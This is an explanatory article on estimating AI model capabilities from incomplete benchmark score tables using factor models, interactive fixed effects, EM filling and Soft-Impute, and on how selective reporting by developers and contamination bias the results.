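# Estimating AI capability factors from incomplete benchmark tables: interactive fixed effects and selective reporting

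## Incomplete benchmark tables and the factor model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run an AI model on it and report a score, usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Developers, the companies and laboratories that build the models, publish a list of scores with each release and choose which benchmarks to include. Combining these lists gives a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and a score wherever somebody has reported one. Most cells are blank, but analysts still use such tables to estimate a few numbers that describe each model's underlying capabilities. They use these numbers to rank models, chart progress over several years and predict unpublished scores. The statistical methods are old. Psychologists developed one branch to compare people who had taken different tests, and economists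 developed another for panel data, which are tables that follow many people, firms or countries over many periods. How far the results can be trusted depends a good deal on why scores are missing, including why developers chose not to report them.

### Scores and blank cells

A benchmark score differs from the capability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on one particular mathematics benchmark, since the ability determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance. A score can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. If a model's training data contained the test questions, which researchers call contamination, the model can answer them from memory. If the answer key contains a mistake, a model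 loses points for a correct answer.

Comparing two models directly requires a benchmark that both have taken, and often there is none (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Benchmarks age quickly, some within months. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a later model such as o3 would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so neither run would be very informative. Accordingly, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, finds the least overlap between benchmarks released far apart in time. Scores are also missing because some benchmarks take too long to run, some experiments are expensive to repeat and some data are kept private by their owners (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*).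 The remaining gaps come from choices about which scores to report. A release may come with forty or more scores and still share few of them with an older model. In the public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 23.3% of the cells hold a score.

### Averages of reported scores

The average of the scores in a model's row depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of its reported benchmarks, so a blank for a hard benchmark raises it. Suppose model A scores 90 on an easy test and 40 on a hard one, while model B scores 80 on the easy test and its developer reports nothing for the hard one. A's average is 65 and B's is 80, although A did better on the only test they share. If B's developer had reported a score of 30 on the hard test, B's average would have been 55.

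*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) measured how missing scores distort rankings by average, using simulations in which the true order of the systems is known. When every system took every test, ranking by averages reproduced that order exactly. Another simulation compared eight security products with a third of the scores missing. By design, weak products faced only easy attacks, while the strongest faced mostly hard ones. The rank correlation between the order by average and the true order (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) fell to 0.809, and the third-best product ranked first. A method that estimates each test's difficulty along with each system's ability recovered the true order perfectly, but Kang had generated the scores from the equation that the method fits, an advantage it would lack on real data. The arithmetic of models A and B is enough to make the case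 against averages without this comparison.

The average does less badly on real scores. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores, hid whole families of related benchmarks, and tested how well several methods could use the remaining scores to predict how models ranked on the hidden benchmarks. An equal-weight average of standardised scores reached a mean rank correlation of 0.765, against 0.815 for the best factor method. Among models with at least three scores on a core set of ten benchmarks, the figures were 0.827 and 0.849. The factor methods' advantage seems to shrink when models have more reported scores, though the two comparisons also differ in their hidden benchmarks. Standardising each benchmark also removes some of the differences in difficulty that remain in a raw average.

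Himmi and colleagues warn that dropping tasks or systems with missing scores can bias the comparison. In a sparse table, it also leaves very little to compare. For 13 benchmarks, the largest complete block that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report has six models.

### The factor model

The factor model deals with the differences between benchmarks by giving numbers to the benchmarks as well as to the models. It is one equation:

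y_it = λ_i'f_t + e_it

Here i stands for an AI model, t for a benchmark, and y_it for the score of model i on benchmark t. The capability vector λ_i is a list of r numbers that describe model i. The benchmark weights f_t are r numbers that describe how strongly scores on benchmark t respond to each of those capabilities. Neither list is observed. The prime mark means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added, giving λ_i1 f_t1 + … + λ_ir f_tr. The number r, called the rank, is small, often one or two. The error e_it is the part of the score that this sum does not explain. For 84 models and 133 benchmarks, a factor model of rank two uses 434 numbers to describe 11,172 cells.

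Bai (2009), in *Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, gives an example from the study of wages. There y_it is the wage of worker i at age t, λ_i lists skills that nobody has measured, such as innate ability, perseverance and motivation, and f_t lists the prices of those skills. One can read benchmark weights the same way, as the number of points that a unit of each capability earns on that benchmark. (Bai's full equation also has a term for observed characteristics such as education, which a plain score table lacks.)

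The factor model can represent benchmark difficulty without a separate term. Bai shows that with r = 2, fixing the second capability of every model at 1 and the first weight of every benchmark at 1 turns the product into a_i + b_t, a level for the model plus a level for the benchmark. Scores also cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so Ho and colleagues write the expected score as an S-shaped function of α_b(C_m − D_b), where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark and α_b its slope. This expands to α_b C_m − α_b D_b, which is again a product of two short lists, (C_m, 1) and (α_b, −α_b D_b), so their model is the factor model on a stretched score scale.

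Panel econometrics and psychology use "factor" and "loading" in opposite ways. In panel econometrics, individuals correspond to the models in a score table and time periods to the benchmarks, so the factor loadings λ_i describe models and the common factors f_t describe benchmarks. Psychologists, and the AI researchers who borrow from them, use "factor" for an ability of the model and "loading" for a property of the test question, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) do in *AI Cartography*. The terms "capability vector" and "benchmark weights" avoid this confusion. Swapping rows and columns is harmless in itself because the equation is symmetric in the two, as Moon and Weidner (2015) note in *Linear Regression for Panel with Unknown Number of Factors*.

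The lack of a natural order among benchmarks matters more. Bai remarks that t need not be calendar time, but ages, for example, are still ordered, and economists can often assume that errors far apart in the sequence are only weakly related. Two coding benchmarks, by contrast, may have correlated errors no matter how the columns are sorted. Bai's theorems hold with correlated errors as long as the correlation is weak, but assuming that a table of AI scores meets this condition extends an assumption from economics to a different kind of data.

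The error includes everything specific to one model on one benchmark, such as contamination, training aimed at that benchmark, and noise. As examples of noise, Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points and that changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5. What counts as error also depends on the rank r, the number of capabilities fitted. When Ho and colleagues fitted one capability per model, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. These gaps are errors in a fit with r = 1, but adding a second capability can account for part of them.

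### A table of nine scores

In a small example, three models have capabilities 1, 2 and 3, and three benchmarks have weights 10, 20 and 30. The rank is one and the errors are zero, so each score is capability times weight. The developer of the third model has not reported its score on the third benchmark, but the equation gives it as 3 × 30 = 90.

| | Benchmark 1 (weight 10) | Benchmark 2 (weight 20) | Benchmark 3 (weight 30) |
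|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (capability 1) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Model 2 (capability 2) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Model 3 (capability 3) | 30 | 60 | blank |

An analyst who sees only the eight scores, not the capabilities or the weights, can still work out the missing one. Model 3 scores three times as high as model 1 on benchmark 1 (30 against 10) and on benchmark 2 (60 against 20). If a single capability determines all the scores, the same ratio must hold on benchmark 3, where model 1 scores 30, so the missing score must be 90. Comparing model 3 with model 2 gives the same answer, because model 3 scores 1.5 times as high on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model 2 scores 60 on benchmark 3.

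The value of 90 depends on the assumption that there is only one capability. With a second capability, the eight scores no longer restrict the blank at all. The rows of models 1 and 2 are proportional, so a rank-two factor model can reproduce the table exactly with any number in the last cell. Errors in the scores can also make the estimates disagree. If model 1 had scored 12 on benchmark 1 instead of 10, a comparison with model 1 on that benchmark would give 75 for the blank, while benchmark 2 would still give 90, and the analyst would need a rule for reconciling them.

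Averages of reported scores are misleading even in this tidy table. Model 3's reported scores average 45, but its full row would average 60. If the score of 20 on benchmark 1 were also missing for model 2, model 2's average would rise from 40 to 50. It would then rank above model 3, even though model 3 is better on every benchmark. The ratios to model 1 would still recover both missing scores.

### Scale, rotation and names

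The eight scores determine the missing score but not the capabilities, because doubling every capability, to 2, 4 and 6, and halving every weight, to 5, 10 and 15, leaves every product unchanged. Moon and Weidner state the general result that the data identify the product λ_i'f_t, but not λ_i and f_t separately unless the analyst adds restrictions.

With two capabilities there is more freedom. Suppose that a model has mathematics capability m and coding capability c, and that a benchmark gives them weights a and b. Then

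ma + cb = ½(m + c)(a + b) + ½(m − c)(a − b)

so the same scores fit a description in terms of overall strength, ½(m + c), and a lean toward mathematics, ½(m − c). Nothing in the table favours either description. Statisticians call this kind of change a rotation. Bai writes it in one line, FΛ' = FAA⁻¹Λ', where F stacks the weights of all the benchmarks, Λ stacks the capability vectors of all the models, and A is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns. Since A has r² free entries, it takes r² restrictions to remove the freedom. Economists commonly require F'F/T, with T the number of benchmarks, to be the identity matrix, which supplies r(r + 1)/2 of them, and Λ'Λ to be diagonal, which supplies the other r(r − 1)/2. Even then one can still flip the sign of a factor and its weights together.

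In the nine-score table, these rules turn the capabilities 1, 2 and 3 into roughly 21.6, 43.2 and 64.8, which are equally valid. Bai and Ng (2013), in *Principal components estimation and identification of static factors*, start from the same fact, that the standard estimates are rotations of the underlying quantities, and work out what further conditions would let an analyst estimate the quantities themselves.

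Published capability scales rest on conventions of this sort. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. The index that grew out of their work instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Because these scores are set by convention, they do not imply that GPT-5 is fifteen per cent more capable. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only under the scale's assumptions.

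Researchers have to name the factors themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their first factor general capability because all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it and the strongest recent models score highest. Kearns, using a different collection of scores, interprets such a dominant factor as a proxy for model size. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the analyst looked at the weights on a second factor and saw something like skill at agentic tasks, in which a model acts in many steps, combined with weakness at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague who saw the same output said "it's Claude", and the five highest models on the factor were all Claude models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their own second factor as a contrast between domains, but four of its top five models are also Claude models, so the estimates are compatible with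 either label.

### Three goals and the reason for a blank

This ambiguity doesn't matter to an analyst who only wants to fill in missing scores, because that requires only the product λ_i'f_t, not the scale, rotation or names of the factors. BenchPress, a method by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, does this with a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores. They acknowledge that it predicts the score one would expect from the public table, which may differ from the result of a controlled re-test. If developers test their own models under favourable settings, accurate predictions of their reported scores will be inflated too.

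Ranking is a different task, and Himmi and colleagues treat it as the final goal of benchmarking. Changing the scale of a single capability doesn't change the order of the models, but with two capabilities there may be no single order. One model may lead in mathematics and trail in coding, so somebody has to decide how much each counts. Accuracy also has to be judged differently for ranking, because a four-point error that may not matter to a user deciding whether to run a test can reverse the order of two models that are two points apart.

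Measuring capability is the most demanding goal because it requires a scale, a name for each factor, some evidence from outside the table that the name is right, and errors with no systematic pattern. The last requirement is hard to meet. Hardy and colleagues tried six structures of underlying abilities on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and in all six, some test questions still had related errors that the abilities did not explain. An analyst who wants to know what a model can do also needs to remove any score inflation caused by contamination, whereas one who wants to know what a developer will report needs to predict it.

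For all three purposes it matters why a cell is blank. The reporting indicator d_it is 1 if the score of model i on benchmark t is available and 0 if it is not. Suppose scores on benchmark 3 in the small table now contain errors, so that models of capability 3 score 80 or 100 with equal chance, an average of 90. If their developers decide at random which scores to publish, the published scores still average 90. The same holds if developers of strong models publish more often than developers of weak ones, because the blanks then depend on capability and not on the errors. But if developers publish the 100s and withhold the 80s, every published score is 100, and collecting more of them makes the wrong average look more certain. Czarnowske and Stammann (2020), in *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, derive their results for panels with random gaps on the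 condition that, given λ_i and f_t, the indicator is independent of the error e_it. This condition fails when developers withhold disappointing scores.

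## Principal components and interactive fixed effects on a complete table

When errors make the comparisons in a score table disagree, researchers usually reconcile them by least squares. They choose the capabilities and benchmark weights whose products have the smallest total squared difference from the scores. Statisticians call this method principal components, and it has an exact solution when the table has no blanks. Interactive fixed effects extend the calculation to include observed test conditions, such as whether a model could use tools.

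### The closest table of rank r

Let Y be a complete table with N models as rows and T benchmarks as columns. Principal components minimises

Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − λ_i'f_t)²

over all capability vectors and benchmark weights with r entries each. The products λ_i'f_t can form any table of rank r or less, so the solution is the table of that kind closest to the data.

*Inferential Theory for Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (Bai, 2003) gives the solution under the restriction F'F/T = I. For any weights F, the best capability vectors come from regressing each model's scores on the weights, which gives Λ = YF/T. The remaining squared error is tr(Y'Y) − tr(F'Y'YF)/T, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term doesn't depend on F, so the best F maximizes tr(F'Y'YF). Its columns are the r eigenvectors of Y'Y with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by √T.

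Y'Y is a square matrix with a row and a column for each benchmark. Its entry for two benchmarks is the sum, over all models, of the product of each model's scores on them. Multiplying an eigenvector by this matrix rescales it without changing its line of direction, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvalue is also the part of the total squared score that one factor accounts for, so the squared error of the rank-r solution is the sum of all but the r largest eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, so Λ'Λ is diagonal, as the usual restrictions require.

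With 90 in the blank cell, the nine-score table gives a Y'Y with a single nonzero eigenvalue, 19,600, whose eigenvector is proportional to (1, 2, 3). Scaling it as described gives benchmark weights of 0.46, 0.93 and 1.39 and the capabilities 21.6, 43.2 and 64.8 from before. Now let model 1 score 12 instead of 10 on benchmark 1. The eigenvalues become about 19,640.6, 3.4 and 0, and the closest table of rank one is:

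| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 30.4 |
| Model 2 | 20.3 | 40.0 | 59.9 |
| Model 3 | 30.4 | 59.9 | 89.9 |

Its squared error is 3.4, compared with 2² = 4 for the original table without the two extra points. Least squares therefore treats most of the two extra points as error but spreads a little of them over the first row and column. Model 3's estimated capability falls from 3 times model 1's to 2.96 times.

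The result depends on the units of the scores, because a benchmark with large numbers contributes more to the squared error. In the simulations in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, Bai and Ng (2002) first subtracted the mean of each series and scaled it to unit variance. Doing this to benchmarks gives them equal influence, but it also removes each benchmark's average score before the factors can explain it.

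### Adding covariates

Suppose x_it is 1 if model i could use tools, such as a code interpreter, on benchmark t, and 0 if it could not. Adding this to the factor model gives

y_it = x_it'β + λ_i'f_t + e_it

where β is the number of points that tools add at a given capability. With several such covariates, x_it and β become lists. The effects λ_i'f_t are "interactive" because they multiply, and "fixed" because the analyst treats them as unknown numbers without assuming a distribution for them. They may be related to x_it in any way, which is useful if developers tend to allow tools for strong models on certain benchmarks.

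In the complete nine-score table, let tools add 6 points, and let each model use them on one benchmark:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 16 (tools) | 20 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 46 (tools) | 60 |
| Model 3 | 30 | 60 | 96 (tools) |

Scores average 52.7 with tools and 36.7 without them, so comparing the averages gives an estimated tool effect of 16 points. Subtracting a level for each model and a level for each benchmark still gives 16. Additive levels cannot represent a stronger model leading by more on benchmarks with larger weights.

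Bai's 2009 estimator minimises the squared error over β, Λ and F together. One way to compute it is to alternate between two steps. The first subtracts x_it'β from the scores, using the current β, and takes the principal components of the remainder. The second subtracts the estimated λ_i'f_t from the original scores and regresses the remainder on x_it to update β. Starting from β = 0 in this table, the successive values are 4, 5.33 and 5.78, and each round closes two thirds of the remaining distance to 6. Bai found that this scheme converged much better in simulations than one that removes the estimated factors from the covariates before each regression.

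Moon and Weidner use an equivalent form that leaves only β to search over:

L(β) = (1/NT) Σ_{k>r} μ_k[(Y − βX)'(Y − βX)]

Here X is the table of x_it and μ_k is the k-th largest eigenvalue. For each β, the formula subtracts the effect of the covariate and adds up the eigenvalues that r factors do not account for. In the example, this sum is 2(6 − β)² for any plausible β, and it is zero at the true value, β = 6. L(β) can be harder to minimize on real tables. Moon and Weidner warn that it may have several local minima, and they advise a grid search or several starting values.

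The choice between additive and interactive effects can matter as much in real data as in this table. *Interactive Fixed Effects for Balanced and Unbalanced Panels*, the guide to the xtife software, relates cigarette sales to prices in 46 American states over 30 years. The coefficient on price is −1.08 with additive effects for states and years, and −0.52 when two interactive factors are added. Nobody knows the true value, so the example can't show which estimate is right.

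### Covariates that follow rows or columns

Tool use in the example varies from cell to cell. If model 3 used tools on every benchmark and the others on none, tool use would add β points to every score in model 3's row. A factor with a weight of 1 on every benchmark, and a capability of β for model 3 and 0 for the others, would have the same effect, so β could not be estimated separately from the factor. The same problem arises in columns when a covariate varies only by benchmark, such as whether the questions are multiple choice. Bai's main theorems exclude both kinds of covariate.

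Bai shows that an analyst can sometimes estimate these effects anyway. The unobserved effects must be truly interactive, the model-level covariates must not be collinear with the capabilities, and the benchmark-level covariates must not be collinear with the weights. In simulations with 100 units and 10 periods, estimates of a unit-level coefficient whose true value was 2 averaged 1.95, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With 100 periods, the standard deviation fell to 0.07. It is doubtful that score tables meet these conditions. If developers give tools only to their most capable models, tool use is close to a measure of capability.

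A covariate can vary across both rows and columns and still cause difficulty. Armstrong, Weidner and Zeleneev (2024), in *Robust Estimation and Inference in Panels with Interactive Fixed Effects*, give the example of a policy that starts on one date for a subset of units. Its indicator has the form of a factor because it is the product of a unit indicator and a period indicator. The equivalent in a score table would be a tool-use indicator that is one for every recent model on every agentic benchmark and zero elsewhere. Moon and Weidner's condition requires a covariate's rank to exceed the number of fitted factors plus the number of true factors. In the nine-score example, X meets this condition because its rank is three and the sum is two.

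### Precision of β and of capabilities

Economists usually want to estimate β. In the wage example, they estimate unmeasured skills to keep them from distorting the estimated return to education, and Moon and Weidner call both λ_i and f_t nuisance parameters. Capability analysts instead want to estimate λ_i, and they control for the effect of tools to do so. Many of the strongest theorems about interactive fixed effects therefore concern β, which matters less to capability analysts.

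Bai (2009) shows that the estimation error in β shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT) when N and T grow at comparable rates, because every cell helps to estimate the same coefficient. Errors that are correlated or have unequal variances shift the estimate by roughly B/N + C/T, where B and C depend on the covariates, the factors and the errors. Bai gives formulas for estimating B and C from the fitted table, so the analyst can subtract the bias without increasing the limiting variance. In the cigarette data, this correction moves the coefficient from −0.524 to −0.528. Czarnowske and Stammann describe a further correction, from a 2017 paper by Moon and Weidner, for covariates that respond to earlier errors.

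These corrections do not help if x_it depends on the error in its own cell. For example, a developer might rerun a model with tools because its score without them was disappointing. Tool use would then be more common where the error is low, and the estimated effect of tools would be too small.

Capabilities are harder to estimate because each model has only one row of the table. Bai (2003) shows that the error in λ_i shrinks like the larger of 1/√T and 1/N, and the error in f_t like the larger of 1/√N and 1/T. These results hold for λ_i and f_t up to the unknown rotation. The error in the fitted product λ_i'f_t shrinks like the larger of 1/√N and 1/√T, so the smaller dimension of the table limits its accuracy. Estimating β as well does not change these rates, because the estimate of β converges much faster.

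If these rates carry over to benchmarks, adding benchmarks to a table improves the capability estimate of a model already in it, while adding models does little. For a complete table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 1/√(NT) is about 0.009 and 1/√T is about 0.087. These are rates, not margins of error, but they suggest how different the two tasks are.

Bai (2003) also checked the theory by simulation, using one factor and independent errors that varied as much as the factor's contribution. With 25 units and 50 periods, the estimated factor had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true one. The factor model treats units and periods symmetrically, so this corresponds to estimating the capabilities of 50 AI models from 25 benchmarks. The high correlation is encouraging for ranking, but in the same setting the estimates varied about 29 per cent more than their calculated standard errors implied.

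Bai's method for computing standard errors when errors are correlated within a unit does not transfer directly to score tables. It gives less weight to pairs of periods that are further apart, and benchmarks have no such order. If an analyst assumes independent errors instead, and contamination has raised a model's scores on several related benchmarks, the standard error of that model's capability will be too small.

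A small T limits estimates of λ_i much more than estimates of β. *Fixed T Estimation of Linear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Higgins, 2021) transforms the data to avoid estimating separate parameters for each unit. Bai's estimator then recovers β from many units even if T stays fixed. No similar method works for λ_i, because a model's own few scores are the main evidence about its capability.

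### Choosing the rank

The formulas so far take r as given. Adding a factor never makes the fit worse, so a rule for choosing r has to charge for each one. Bai and Ng compare the average squared residual V(k) for different numbers of factors k. One of their criteria is

IC(k) = ln V(k) + k · ((N + T)/(NT)) · ln min(N, T)

and the estimated rank is the k that makes it smallest. The penalty must go to zero as the table grows, or it would eventually exclude real factors. It must also shrink more slowly than 1/min(N, T), which is roughly the improvement that a superfluous factor gains by fitting noise. For a complete table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, the charge is 0.086 per factor, so another capability would have to reduce the average squared residual by about 8 per cent to earn its place.

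Bai and Ng prove that criteria of this kind select the true number of factors in large enough tables. In their simulations, the estimates were precise when both dimensions of the table were at least 40. With 100 units and 10 periods, all their proposed criteria gave eight factors, the maximum allowed, although the data had only one. A table with many models and ten benchmarks would have the same shape.

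Other methods choose the number of factors directly from the eigenvalues. Eigenvalue-ratio methods, which Ahn and Horenstein proposed in 2013, pick the number at which the ratio of one eigenvalue to the next is largest. Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of artificial data that have no common factors, made for instance by shuffling the scores within each benchmark. Shuffling also removes correlation between the benchmarks' errors, so if two coding benchmarks share contaminated questions, the resulting correlation can be counted as a capability.

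Methods for choosing the number of factors may also disagree widely. Moon and Weidner applied ten criteria to divorce rates in 48 American states over 33 years, and the answers ranged from one factor to nine. Five of the criteria gave nine only because that was the maximum allowed, and they gave ten when the maximum was raised to ten.

Using too many factors may not matter much for estimating β. Moon and Weidner prove that the estimate's limiting distribution is unchanged as long as the number of fitted factors is at least the true number. The extra factors mostly fit noise, and noise unrelated to the covariates does not bias the estimate. Using too few factors can be far worse, because an omitted factor related to the covariates distorts the estimate however large the table is. The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed errors with equal variances, though the result also held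 in simulations with other errors. Moon and Weidner also construct a case with no true factors in which fitting one slows the estimate's convergence from 1/√(NT) to 1/√N. In that case the errors and the covariate share a pattern, so a factor that fits the errors also removes part of the covariate.

The divorce data partly support the theorem. Moon and Weidner estimated how a law allowing one spouse to divorce without the other's consent changed the divorce rate three to four years later. The estimate was 0.016 divorces per 1,000 people with no factors, 0.116 with one, and between 0.147 and 0.242 with two to nine. It was steadier with two or more factors but still varied considerably. Moon and Weidner describe the results as stable, but they leave aside the coefficient on the previous year's divorce rate, which fell from 0.62 with one factor to −0.03 with nine.

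An extra factor that is harmless in a regression can mislead someone who wants to interpret λ_i, because it can appear as a spurious skill in a model's capability profile. If we fit two capabilities to the nine-score table with 12 in the corner, the fit becomes perfect, and the second capability comes out at about 1.03 for model 1, −0.16 for model 2 and −0.24 for model 3. This looks like a special talent of model 1 but reflects only two stray points in one cell. Moon and Weidner show that, under their assumptions, surplus factors in large tables approach the leading principal components of the errors.

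Using too few factors, by contrast, blends distinct capabilities into one estimate. If models differ in both mathematics and coding and the analyst fits one factor, the weight each capability gets depends on which benchmarks are in the table. Adding ten coding benchmarks could then change the models' ranking even if every existing score stayed the same.

The true number of factors may also be infinite. *Linear Panel Regressions with Two-Way Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2021) treats a more general form of unobserved difference as a model with infinitely many factors. It suggests that least squares can still estimate β if the number of fitted factors grows with the table. If benchmark scores are a nonlinear function of capability and difficulty, this would be a reason to fit more factors than there are abilities, but the extra factors would be even harder to name.

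### Weak factors

The standard theorems assume strong factors, meaning that Λ'Λ/N and F'F/T approach matrices with no zero eigenvalues as the table grows. Each capability must therefore keep varying across the models and keep affecting scores across the benchmarks. An image-reading capability might fail this condition in a table where only three of 133 benchmarks contain images.

A weak factor can bias the estimate of β more than a strong factor or no factor. Armstrong and colleagues simulated tables of 100 units and 50 periods with one factor of varying strength. The least-squares estimates of β centred on the true value when the factor was strong or had no effect. When the factor was weak, the estimates were heavily biased, and conventional confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. The weak factor was too small for principal components to distinguish from noise, but it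 was correlated with the covariate and large enough to distort the estimates.

Their remedy starts with a preliminary estimate of the factor part, λ_i'f_t, in every cell and subtracts it from the outcomes. They then calculate an upper bound on the nuclear norm of the estimate's error, which is the sum of the error's singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues used above). They estimate β as a weighted sum of the adjusted outcomes, with weights that limit the bias any error within the bound could cause, and widen the confidence interval to cover the remaining bias. The analyst has to supply only an upper limit on the number of factors, but the covariate must still vary in ways that a few factors cannot explain.

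Staying valid under weak factors requires a wider interval. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result by Zhu (2019) that no interval can do this and also match the performance of Bai's interval when factors are strong. In their simulations, the new intervals were often conservative, but they were about as wide as the usual intervals would be if their coverage were corrected using knowledge of the truth.

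The method protects only the estimate of β. It allows for a weak factor without having to recover it, but an analyst who wants to rank models by their skill with images has to recover that factor. Adding benchmarks without images would not make that easier, because they carry almost no information about the skill.

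## How the estimators handle blank cells

The eigenvector solution for a complete table needs every cell, because each entry of Y'Y adds up products over all the models. When some scores are missing, least squares can count only the reported ones, and the problem becomes to minimise

Σ_i Σ_t d_it (y_it − λ_i'f_t)²

where the reporting indicator d_it drops the blanks. No formula gives the answer directly. Some methods approach it by filling the blanks over and over, while others change the calculation so that eigenvectors work again. Economists built all of them for panel data, and applying them to AI scores is an inference from one kind of table to another.

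### Repeated filling

The oldest of these methods is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Stock and Watson adapted to factor models in 1998. It puts a provisional number in each blank, computes the principal components of the completed table, and replaces the provisional numbers with the new fitted values λ_i'f_t, leaving the reported scores unchanged. It repeats the last two steps until the filled values settle.

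In the nine-score table, with one capability and a 0 in the blank at the start, the algorithm gives these values:

| Round | Value in the blank | Squared error on the eight reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4 | 1,183 |
| 2 | 46.8 | 494 |
| 3 | 56.4 | 258 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 94 |
| 10 | 80.7 | 14 |
| 20 | 87.9 | 0.7 |

The first value is low because the closest table of rank one is fitted to the 0 in the corner as well as to the pattern in the other eight cells. Each round replaces the corner with a higher number, which lowers the next estimate less, so the values approach 90.

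The squared error on the reported scores can't rise from one round to the next. Each round starts with the blanks filled by the old fitted values, so all of the old fit's error is on the reported scores. The new principal components give the rank-r table with the smallest total error, so their total is no larger than the old fit's. Their error on the reported scores is part of that total, so it can't exceed the old fit's error on those scores.

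The algorithm can be slow, however, so a small change in the last round is poor evidence that it has converged. Near 90, each round closes only about 13 per cent of the remaining gap. An analyst who stopped as soon as a round changed the value by less than one point would stop in round 13, at 84.

The algorithm can also stop immediately at a meaningless number. If the analyst fits two capabilities to this table, any number in the blank corner gives an exact fit, so the algorithm never changes the starting value. An analyst who started from 0 would report a predicted score of 0. The same thing can happen in a single row of a larger table if that row's model has fewer reported scores than the number of capabilities being fitted.

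EM filling runs on any pattern of blanks, but the pattern affects whether the result is close to the truth. Bai, Liao and Yang (2015), in *Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Effects*, combined it with interactive fixed effects and found in extensive simulations that it was generally consistent, meaning the estimates approach the true values as the panel grows. Czarnowske and Stammann point out that those simulations don't show how to do inference, such as calculating standard errors. Jin, Miao and Su (2021) provided the first formal results for EM filling in factor models, assuming that every cell is equally likely to be blank.

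### Starting values

Limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted answers is also permitted, and the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, so every downhill path leads to the lowest level. Averaging two rank-one tables can produce a table that is not rank one. For example, a table with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one, and so does a table with its only 1 in the bottom right corner, but their average has rank two. Non-convexity does no harm when the table is complete, because the eigenvectors give the lowest point directly. With blanks, an algorithm that only moves downhill can stop at a point that is not the lowest.

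Even the nine-score table has such a trap. With one capability, EM filling converges to 90 from any starting value above −50. From a start of −60, the next two values are −75 and −88, and the value keeps falling without limit. The squared error on the reported scores also falls, but toward 2,500 rather than 0. The fit approaches the reported scores of model 3 and those on benchmark 3, and the remaining error is in the other four scores. Because the steps keep getting smaller, a stopping rule would eventually halt the algorithm at some large negative score.

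Bad starting values are hard to recognize in a table with thousands of blanks. A raw test score of −60 is clearly a bad start, but negative values are normal once an analyst has subtracted each benchmark's mean. An analyst can try several starting points, as with L(β), but it is better to start from an estimate that comes from a convex problem.

### Soft-Impute and its correction

A convex version of the problem replaces the limit on the rank with a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. It minimises

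½ Σ_i Σ_t d_it (y_it − m_it)² + ν‖M‖_*

over all tables M with entries m_it, where ‖M‖_* is the nuclear norm and ν the strength of the penalty. A sufficiently strong penalty sets the smaller singular values to zero, which lowers the rank without fixing it in advance.

*Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices* (2009) solves this problem with an algorithm called Soft-Impute. Like EM filling, it puts the current guess in the blanks. It then computes the singular values of the completed table, subtracts ν from each, sets any negative results to zero, and rebuilds the table from the reduced values to get the next guess. EM filling instead keeps the r largest singular values in full and discards the rest. Soft-Impute works through a decreasing series of penalties, starting each from the previous penalty's solution.

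Subtracting ν shrinks the singular values that reflect real capabilities as well as those that reflect noise. The complete nine-score table has a single nonzero singular value, 140, so a penalty of 14 would lower every fitted score by 10 per cent. The fitted value for a blank cell can fall much further, because there is no reported score for it to match. If the corner score of 90 is blank, Soft-Impute fills the cell with 50 for any penalty below about 17, however small. Putting 50 in the corner instead of 90 reduces the table's nuclear norm from 140 to 134 without worsening the fit to the reported scores.

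The size of the error here is not typical, because three models and three benchmarks are far too few for this method and the missing score is the largest in the table. But the bias is a general problem. Xiong and Pelger (2019) note in *Large Dimensional Latent Factor Modeling with Missing Observations* that it generally prevents individual fitted values from converging to the true ones.

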